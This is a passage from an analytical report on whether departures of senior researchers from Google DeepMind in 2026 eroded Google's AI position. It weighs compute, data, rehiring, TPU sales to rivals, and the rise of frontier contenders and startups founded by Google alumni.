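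Even this remainder could be chance, since the changes in the other three companies' share prices differed by as much as two percentage points. The Nasdaq is a worse match than those companies because it includes chipmakers, many of which rose that day for the same reason that Alphabet and Amazon fell. Using it would leave a bigger fall of about 3.3% after accounting for the SpaceX loss. Jumper's move may also have made investors doubt all the big technology companies, in which case subtracting the others' losses hides part of the effect.

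StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) also blamed a court's refusal to give YouTube a new trial in a case about social media addiction. But that news was already old, as the judge had ruled on June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The jury's award was also only $6 million. An interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is a more plausible influence because it came out on the Sunday. He described AI as increasingly a commodity, which is bad news for any company spending heavily to build it.

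The market's response to Shazeer's exit also weakens the popular explanation. Investors already knew about it on June 18, and Alphabet's shares rose 1.17% that day, as Ehsan reported. Shazeer helped lead Gemini, while Jumper was best known for predicting the shapes of proteins, so investors worried about Google's model lead should have reacted more strongly to Shazeer's exit. The second resignation may have convinced them that there was a pattern, but it would still be odd for them to react only when the person less central to Gemini left.

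A month later, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% in a day without a prominent resignation to explain the drop. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion and, in the second quarter, had spent more cash than it brought in for the first time since it went public in 2004. Spending was evidently enough to cause a larger fall than the one in June.

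## The argument that compute, data and rehiring kept Google's position

People who think Google kept its position despite the departures usually point to the data centers, search engine, YouTube and advertising profits that the researchers could not take with them.

This argument holds only if compute matters more to a frontier model's performance than the skill of particular people. Google must also have more compute than its rivals, or make up for any shortfall with better data and easier access to users. When an important researcher leaves, Google must be able to find a replacement or pay to bring that person back.

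### Compute and performance in 809 models

The best evidence that compute matters most comes from an MIT study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to find out how much of the difference in scores came from compute and how much from "secret sauce," meaning methods that one developer has and others lack.

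They first worked out each model's training compute:

c = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and about 2 trillion training tokens, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

They then fitted this equation to all the models at once:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

The left side is the model's score, y, converted to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. On the right, β is the benefit of ten times more compute. The period effect, δₜ, is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, νⱼ, is the same for all of one company's models and represents its secret sauce. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

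The estimate for β was 0.79, which means that ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β shows how much compute it is worth. The period effect for the newest models was 0.692, so:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in late 2024 could therefore reach a given score with about 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023.

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%.

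| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that increase alone was enough to account for the whole rise in performance. By the same method, compute contributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues summarize this as 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

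That percentage applies to how the best model of its time got so good, but not to why one leading company's model beats another's. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. The developer explained 14%, and the individual model explained the largest share, 47%.

Among models from the same company, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If two such models had the same amount of compute and the weaker one scored 50%, the stronger one would score about 78%. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, fine-tuning and specialization explain much of this variation. Experienced researchers work on all three, so a company with plenty of chips could still suffer if it lost the people who use them well.

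Google's developer effect of 0.627 means that it used compute about six times as efficiently as small developers did. This did not make Google stand out, since the same calculation gives about nine times for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. However, the estimates for those two companies are so imprecise that the order could easily be wrong.

Proprietary methods mattered more for small models. Microsoft's models, many of them small, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50 between Google's Flan-UL2 and an Nvidia model with only 4 billion parameters. Clever methods can greatly help a company match an older Google model, but overtaking Google's newest model takes a lot of chips.

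### What the MIT study cannot show about departures

The study left out reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute those models use while answering. All the leading models of 2026 reason before they answer, so the results describe an earlier stage of the competition. When the researchers added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor.

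The study also relied mainly on one test. A second test, of difficult math problems, gave similar results for the frontier, with compute contributing about three quarters of the best model's performance. But the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold on the second test, compared with 41-fold on the first. Neither test measures coding, where Google had the most trouble in 2026.

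Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates that they describe as very uncertain. Without these companies' models, DeepSeek V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model of the last period. Compute then adds 1.5 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still about twice as much as shared methods add.

A more important problem for judging the departures is that the equation gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so it cannot show a company getting worse. If Google had lost several important people in 2024 and its next models had suffered, the decline would have appeared in the equation as a peculiarity of those models.

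Compute also depends partly on people, because investors give money to researchers they trust. Discovery Loop, for example, raised about $28 million per employee within four months of its founding. Dean reports that the company received thousands of job applications within 24 hours of its launch and already runs experiments on a scale similar to much larger organizations. If the company builds a strong model, a study like this one would attribute the model's performance to compute, even though the company raised the money for that compute partly on its founders' reputations.

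Google has large profits, so it does not need famous researchers to raise money the way its rivals do. When a well-known researcher leaves Google for a company that depends on investors, that company may gain funding to pay for compute as well as know-how.

### Whether copying can close a ten-fold gap

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not keep up by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling a stronger model.

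If a new technique lets every company train a model with half the compute, a company with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much. A technique narrows the gap only if it gives the company with less compute a bigger benefit. Epoch AI doubts that new techniques do this, because testing them takes compute and because some of the best ones, including the transformer, save more compute as models get larger.

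Hiring doesn't clearly favor the poorer company either, since researchers move in both directions and richer companies can pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Distillation does help the poorer company more, but not by enough. Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

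This helps Google against a small startup like Character.AI. But Google's main rivals in 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has nowhere near ten times as much compute as either. Anthropic itself spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### How much compute Google DeepMind can use

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates its total at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million of that, with an uncertainty range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

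The H100 is a common unit for adding up different chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion ignores differences in memory and software, although it works fairly well for training.

Google is also adding chips quickly. Alphabet's capital spending, which goes mostly to data centers and their equipment, reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

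Even Google's profits do not cover all this. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. Google can still borrow far more easily than a startup, but it now depends partly on outside investors too.

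Owning the most chips does not mean that Google's researchers can use the most. Search, YouTube and cloud customers need chips as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer actually used in December 2025, for research, training and serving its products:

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
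| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI may have had slightly more compute to work with than Google DeepMind, even though OpenAI owns very few chips and DeepMind's parent company owns a quarter of the world's total. The estimated ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

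The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders have to guess how Google divides its chips. The best estimate is that the lab gets a little under a third of what Google owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, published a few months earlier, estimated slightly under half, which would have given Google DeepMind much more compute than OpenAI. Google could presumably give its researchers a larger share if it were willing to turn away paying customers or slow other products.

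Google thus owns more compute than its rivals, but it is unproven that its AI researchers have more to use. OpenAI's compute also grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, and the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

The estimates also suggest that small differences in compute do not decide who leads. Google DeepMind had about a third more than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic's best model passed Google's within weeks. By the MIT study's figures, a third more training compute would raise a score of 50% to only about 52%. The difference between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same company is more than ten times as large. The comparison is rough because companies do not use all their chips for training and the study covers older models. Still, it suggests that a developer needs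 an enormous amount of compute to join the leading group, but its position there depends much more on how well it uses that compute.

### Google's data and its existing users

Google has access to an unusual amount of data. It owns YouTube, which has a huge collection of videos, and its search engine, the world's most popular, records what people look for and which results they choose. The Gemini app adds conversations with a billion users.

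The claim that Google's special data makes Gemini better than its rivals is mostly unsupported. Leading developers keep their data mixtures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this data Google uses for training or what difference it makes. The law or Google's promises to its customers may also keep some of it, such as years of private email, out of training.

The MIT study offers an indirect test, because good data should let a company get higher scores from the same compute. Google's models had no clear advantage of this kind over OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But MMLU-Pro tests written questions, and YouTube data might help more with understanding video. In coding, the most useful data may come from programmers correcting an AI agent as they work, and Google's rivals had the more successful coding tools for much of 2026.

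There is better evidence that access to users helped Google keep its position. Its best model trailed those of its main rivals for almost all of the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from search and related products still rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If many people had been leaving Google for a better chatbot, we would expect that number to fall.

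One less encouraging sign was slower growth in clicks on Google's ads, which Rijo put at 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year. That could be an early effect of people getting answers elsewhere, or of Google's own AI answers giving them less reason to click.

A large audience gives Google time to recover from a weak model, because people who use Search every day do not leave when Google's model scores a few points lower on a benchmark. It helps less with customers such as software companies, which compare coding models closely and can switch between them in an afternoon.

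### The Character.AI deal

In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer and de Freitas through a license-and-hire deal, in which a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup.

The $2.7 billion price was high for a few people but small next to what Google spends on chips. It is less than five days of Alphabet's capital spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A researcher who finds a way to get 5% more out of $60 billion worth of chips adds $3 billion in value, so Shazeer would not have needed to stay very long to justify the deal.

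Google got at least some of what it paid for when it rehired him, since its models took first place on the ECI twice while he was helping to lead Gemini. It is unclear how much he contributed, because Dean and Vinyals shared the leadership and Google was adding a great deal of compute at the same time.

The same arithmetic weakens the argument that compute protects Google when researchers leave. A 5% improvement is worth far more to a company with $60 billion of chips than to one with $1 billion, so the more Google spends on compute, the more it has to lose when a good researcher leaves. OpenAI and Anthropic can make the same calculation, which helps explain why they are willing to pay so much to hire from Google.

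Rehiring someone is also temporary, and in one sense the deal that brought Shazeer back made his second departure more damaging than his first. When he left in 2021, he went to a startup that could not afford to stay at the frontier. In 2026 he joined OpenAI, which had about as much compute as Google DeepMind, after almost two years of learning how Google built its latest models.

Google has had less trouble replacing researchers and engineers in general, since DeepMind still hires more of them than it loses. It has relied on people who were already there, such as Kavukcuoglu, for its most senior positions. It is less clear whether Google can replace the few people whose judgment affects a whole generation of models, and neither the money nor the position was enough to keep one of them, Shazeer.

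### Explanations for Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon eight weeks after Dean left, and the model closed most of the gap with the leaders. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. If that explanation is right, Gemini 4 is the best evidence that Google can lose famous researchers and still recover.

Oreskovic reported that employees who had used Argon told Bloomberg it was so large that it might be expensive to run. Larger models generally need more compute to train, so Argon's size is what we would expect if Google had used its chips to catch up. Google could also have paid for such a model more easily than most companies.

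But Google had good reasons to favor this explanation, because it was trying to reassure investors about its record spending and employees about the recent departures. "Organizational investment" is vague, and could include promoting new leaders, moving researchers to Gemini from other projects and changing how teams work together. These are ways of getting more out of people, so even by Google's own account, chips were not the only reason it kept its position.

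Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had also been working on Gemini until that summer. Developers make many of the important decisions about a model, including its size, design and data, long before its release. Argon may have been good partly because of choices the three of them had made.

Compute alone also does not easily explain the timing. Google already owned more AI compute than anyone else when it fell six points behind on the ECI in April, so something other than the amount of compute it owned must have changed by September. Google may have given Gemini a larger share of its chips, fixed the problems that had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, or simply finished a training run that had been going well.

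These explanations are hard to separate now, but they imply different outcomes. If compute was the main cause, the first generation of models that Google develops entirely without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals should keep up with the leaders for as long as Google's compute does. If the three researchers' work was the main cause, Google should start to fall behind again in 2027 or later, even with plenty of chips. If better organization was the main cause, Google should also improve at things that don't depend on chips, such as meeting its own deadlines.

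The early signs on deadlines are good. After missing three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall. But Argon, Carbon and Neon all belong to the Gemini 4 family and may share much of the same work, so they are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

### Selling chips to rivals

Google also earns money from the companies its researchers leave to join. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. That is more than Anthropic has promised to Amazon ($110.0 billion) or Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Google receives the money only as it delivers the capacity.

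Other companies want TPUs as well. Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, reports that over two days in late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy them and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Parekh also reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve TPUs. This is much more than Anthropic has committed to Google itself, presumably because some of the chips will come through other companies. Broadcom, for example, planned to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI (2026).

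Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Google called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). The cloud business's operating profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, an increase equal to about four fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total operating profit.

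Google also owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic's planned public offering includes an option for Google to buy another $10 billion of shares at the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets.

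In a good quarter, gains on such stakes can exceed what Google's ordinary business earns. Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from its holdings in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). It recorded a loss of $8.66 billion in the third quarter, so these holdings are not a steady source of money for buying chips.

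Google arranged its stake in Discovery Loop almost as soon as the founders left. MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026) reported the planned investment the day after Dean's exit. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the seed round, and Alphabet joined along with several other firms and more than 200 individuals. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Alphabet will share in the profit, but it will not have exclusive use of the founders' work as it did when they were employees.

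Google earns this income by giving up exclusive use of some of its TPUs, which cannot train Gemini while Anthropic rents them. Anthropic uses most of its compute to develop new models. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Some of the chips Google rents out are therefore helping Anthropic build models that compete with Gemini.

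Refusing to sell to Anthropic might not help Google much. Anthropic already rents computing capacity from Amazon and Microsoft, and both Anthropic and Google now rent it from SpaceX. Without Google's chips, Anthropic might have had to pay more or grow more slowly, but it would still have been a serious rival, and Google would have lost the income.

The sales do make Google's share of the world's compute a less reliable sign of its strength. Epoch AI's estimate counts every TPU as Google's, so it will need to change as other companies buy their own. The TPUs that Google keeps but rents to Anthropic also give it no advantage over Anthropic.

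## Whether departures added frontier developers

More companies can build a model close to the frontier now than in 2022, but former Google researchers founded or led only a minority of the newcomers. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, five developers moved to within ten ECI points of the best model. One, Elon Musk's xAI, began with a team drawn largely from Google. The others were Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

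### Counting the contenders

A frontier contender is a developer whose best released model is within a stated distance of the best one anywhere. Ten ECI points is a reasonable distance, equal to about eight and a half months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The error interval around a typical 2026 score is also about ten points wide, so a much tighter limit would separate developers whose scores are not reliably different.

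With a ten-point limit, Epoch AI's data give four contenders at the end of 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. On June 16, 2026, there were eight: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. DeepSeek had dropped out, 11.6 points behind the leader. Other limits give very different counts:

| Largest gap allowed | Contenders, end of 2024 | Contenders, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
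| 5 points | 1 | 2 |
| 7 points | 1 | 4 |
| 10 points | 4 | 8 |
| 15 points | 9 | 10 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 |
| 7 months | 8 | 8 |

The last two rows use the time since a rival first passed the developer's best score. By that measure the number of contenders either halved or stayed the same, while under the ten-point limit it doubled. The results differ because of OpenAI's o1. The top score rose by almost 13 points in the last four months of 2024, so a developer could be far behind in points but only a few months behind in time.

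The effect of o1 also shows how quickly the number of developers near the frontier can fall. On September 1, 2024, at least six developers were within five points of the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four months later, no other developer was within five points of OpenAI. None of the others had become worse at building models, and most had improved.

The ECI has no scores for models released in 2022, so a count of contenders at the end of that year must use training compute, a cruder measure. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by a speculative estimate. The next largest released models in Epoch AI's data, from Meta and the BigScience research project, took a sixth and a seventh as much, respectively. Google had trained PaLM with nearly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had not released it. By this measure, there was one contender at the end of 2022, or two if unreleased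 models count.

A different index shows a larger change in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on July 17 that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it), Z.ai and Meta. Google was not among them, and Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked all six above it in early September.

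Part of that jump comes from using a fixed score as the threshold. On an older version of the same index, at least six developers had passed 50 by April, including Google, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Artificial Analysis. The tests then became harder, and most of those developers fell below 50. But the gap between the leaders did shrink in July, when Claude Fable 5's lead over the next-best model fell from four points to one and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third, three points behind Fable. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the remaining gap between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

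### Which contenders have Google alumni

An alumni lab is an AI developer founded or technically led by former Google Brain, DeepMind or Google DeepMind researchers. The table sorts 15 well-known developers, excluding Google, by whether they are alumni labs and whether they were within ten points of the frontier at the end of 2024 or in June 2026.

| | Contender at either date | Not a contender at either date |
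|---|---|---|
| Alumni lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Mistral, Cohere, Character.AI, Inflection, Adept, Reka, Essential AI |
| Not an alumni lab | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | None of the 15 |

A 16th company, ByteDance, is hard to classify. It became an alumni lab in early 2025, when Yonghui Wu, a senior Google researcher, took charge of its foundational AI research. But it was already building large models before then. Epoch AI's data contain no score for its main models, so its distance from the frontier is unknown.

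Several other classifications are open to argument:

- OpenAI had many founders, and Ilya Sutskever was only one of them. But he directed its research from the start.
- Anthropic's link with Google is indirect, through OpenAI.
- Mistral has three founders. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta.
- Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was an intern at Google Brain while he was a doctoral student, and wrote papers with Google's Quoc Le. An internship gives someone less access to tacit know-how than years on the staff, so Moonshot is in the second row.
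- Cohere's Aidan Gomez was also only an intern at Google, but his co-founder Nick Frosst was a researcher there.
- Meta has hired many people from DeepMind. It had a large AI lab of its own long before that, however, and it chose leaders from elsewhere for the group that built its 2026 models.

Most of the alumni labs in the right-hand column have no ECI score, partly because Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks. Inflection and Reka might have briefly qualified as contenders in early 2024. Inflection announced that March that its newest model came close to GPT-4, which had just lost first place. Mistral was 2.5 points behind the leader that summer, but 14 points behind by the start of 2025.

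Three of the ten alumni labs in the table reached the frontier, compared with all five of the others. This gap arises because people remember a startup with famous founders even if it fails, whereas a company with unknown founders becomes well known only by succeeding, so it isn't evidence that hiring from Google is harmful. Many other developers belong in the empty cell, for those without alumni that fell short of the frontier. Amazon's best model was 19 points behind at the end of 2024, and MiniMax's was 14 points behind in June 2026. The table can therefore show whether any developer reached the frontier without Google alumni or fell short with them, but not how much alumni improved a company's chances.

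### DeepSeek and the case against necessity

The lower left cell would be empty if developers needed former Google researchers to reach the frontier, but it contains Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The last three would remain even if Meta and Moonshot moved to the top row. Alibaba built its Qwen models with an in-house team, and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

DeepSeek is the most striking of the three. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund and hired mostly from Chinese universities. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 133.0 on the ECI. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, scored 129.0 and used more than 11 times as much training compute. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and it scored within about three points of o1.

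V3 was also close to the best conventional models on other tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four benchmarks from that period into one score, on which V3 got 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 95.5. GPT-4o had come out about seven months before V3.

DeepSeek qualified as a contender by only 0.3 points. The true gap may have been larger, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. But R1 was much closer than V3, and several Chinese companies later reached the ten-point range, so the case does not depend on one narrow result.

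A better objection is that DeepSeek depended on Google alumni indirectly. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Shazeer and others published the modern form of this design in 2017, while they worked at Google. This supports the view that the departures weren't necessary, because DeepSeek could have read the paper even if the researchers had stayed. The objection is stronger for R1, which followed o1, because at least three of o1's 21 foundational contributors had worked at Google. If they had stayed there and OpenAI had found the method behind o1 a year later, DeepSeek might have developed R1 later too.

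Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first model of the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match the first of the current era of AI agents. They chose which models and benchmarks define each era, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgment. If the figures are roughly right, companies without Google alumni are catching up faster, regardless of which company leads.

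The evidence that a developer can do without Google alumni is weaker for leading the field than for following, which is easier. Every model that held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026 came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had Google alumni in their founding teams. But by Epoch AI's best estimates, the same three companies also used the most compute at the end of 2025, so money and chips could explain their position. xAI had both Google alumni and a great deal of compute, and it never led.

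### Startups that did not reach the frontier

The alumni startups show that having people from Google was not enough to make a company a frontier developer. Adept and Essential AI are a strong test of this because Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who co-wrote the transformer paper, helped start both. Inflection's founders included Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, one of DeepMind's leading researchers.

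These three companies and Character.AI all ended up losing key people to a larger company:

| Startup | Who hired its leaders or team | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 |
| Essential AI | Nvidia | June 2026 |

The first three were license-and-hire deals. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license Inflection's models and hire most of its staff.

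Every buyer on that list owned or sold a large share of the world's AI chips. The researchers evidently had skills that rich companies wanted, but most of the startups lacked the resources to use them at the frontier. Inflection's first model took about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Adept raised around $415 million in total. When Amazon hired its founders, Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

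Capital cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was planning one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips. It stopped competing at the frontier less than two weeks after announcing a model it compared with GPT-4. Its chatbot, Pi, had won users but earned little, and each new model would have cost more than the last. New leading models were also arriving faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that the average interval between them fell from 213 days before o1 to 51 days in the period of AI agents. A startup that catches up once therefore has to pay to do it again within months. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep paying because they had large revenues or investors who continued to fund them.

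Adept wanted to build software that could operate a computer for office workers, and Character.AI made chatbots for entertainment. Neither needed the world's best general-purpose model to succeed, so their failure to reach the frontier is weaker evidence than Inflection's, although Adept had at first meant to build general intelligence as well.

The deals removed four independent companies that might have grown into contenders. But Suleyman went to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Microsoft then began building larger models of its own instead of relying entirely on OpenAI. People whose startup had failed could therefore still add a serious developer if they joined a company with enough chips.

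### The startups of 2026

Investors have since given former Google researchers much more money to try again. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, uses the word "neolabs" for the frontier AI companies founded in the past two years, many of them by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four have strong links with Google:

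| Company | People from Google | Funding | Aim | Known releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion (April 2026) | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning | No public model |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | $2 billion (October 2025) | Open-weight frontier models | Asimov, an agent that answers questions about a company's code |
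| Recursive Superintelligence | Tim Rocktäschel, among several founders | Reportedly at least $500 million (spring 2026) | AI that improves itself | No public model |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | $1.2 billion (by December 2026) | Automating the research cycle | No public model |

None of them has yet shown that it can build a frontier model. The first three existed in July, but none was among the six leading developers Artificial Analysis listed that month. Discovery Loop was four months old in December, so its lack of a model is very weak evidence about its chances.

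Ineffable is a good example of how much money a company can raise on reputation before it has a product. According to Kahn, its first funding round valued the company at $5 billion and was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Four of the six people it later hired as "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that beat top *StarCraft II* players, so the company gained part of a team that already knew how to work together.

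Whether this money is enough depends on whether a company wants to follow the frontier or lead it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The final training run would need:

9.7 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.7 million chip-hours

That comes to about $13 million. On the same assumptions, xAI's Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million to train in 2025, because Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its compute is 50 times higher. V4 Pro still scored 2.6 points higher on the ECI, but it came out nine months later, when its developers could build on better methods and learn from stronger models.

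Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, staff and data. Still, $1 billion should be enough for a well-run startup to get close to the frontier once, but it would not be enough to stay there for long. The four companies' funding totals about $4.8 billion, which would cover roughly five weeks of compute at the rate of $50 billion a year that OpenAI committed to spend in 2026.

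The founders may hope to avoid this contest by finding a better method. Silver wants Ineffable's systems to learn mainly by trial and error, while most of its rivals start by training on huge amounts of human text. o1's success gives investors some reason to take such a bet seriously, because one new method put OpenAI more than seven points ahead of every other developer within four months. But OpenAI already had a strong language model and a lot of compute when it developed o1. A startup with a comparable idea would also have to scale it up before larger companies copied it.

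If Ineffable succeeded, the ECI might not reflect it, because a system that discovered new mathematics or controlled robots unusually well could score poorly on tests designed for language models, just as AlphaFold would. The company might then be important without becoming a frontier contender.

### What a count shows about cause

The number of frontier developers rose in the same years that alumni labs grew, but ChatGPT's success also persuaded investors to spend far more on AI. Meta, DeepSeek and others released models that anybody could study and adapt, and researchers kept publishing methods. Any of these could have added frontier developers even if nobody had left Google.

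The order in which the contenders arrived suggests that departures may have mattered more for creating Google's first rivals than for the later increase in numbers. OpenAI was already a contender in 2022, and Anthropic had joined it by the end of 2024. Only one of the five later contenders was an alumni lab, or two if Yang's internship counts.

It is tempting to estimate the effect by taking the alumni labs out of the June 2026 data. This gives a surprising answer:

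| Developers included | Within 5 points of the best | Within 10 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 8 |
| All except OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 5 | 7 |

Without those three, Google would have the best model, with a score of 155.07. The frontier would be six points lower, which would put DeepSeek and MiniMax within ten points of it, and the number of companies within five points would more than double. Alumni labs added companies near the frontier, but they also raised it, which made it harder for other companies to qualify.

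The calculation unrealistically assumes that the remaining developers' scores would not have changed. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese companies would have had fewer strong models to imitate or distill, and Google would have had less reason to hurry. But investors who could not fund OpenAI or Anthropic might have funded another American company, whose founders might also have come from Google, or from Meta or a university. Nobody can observe which of these would have happened.

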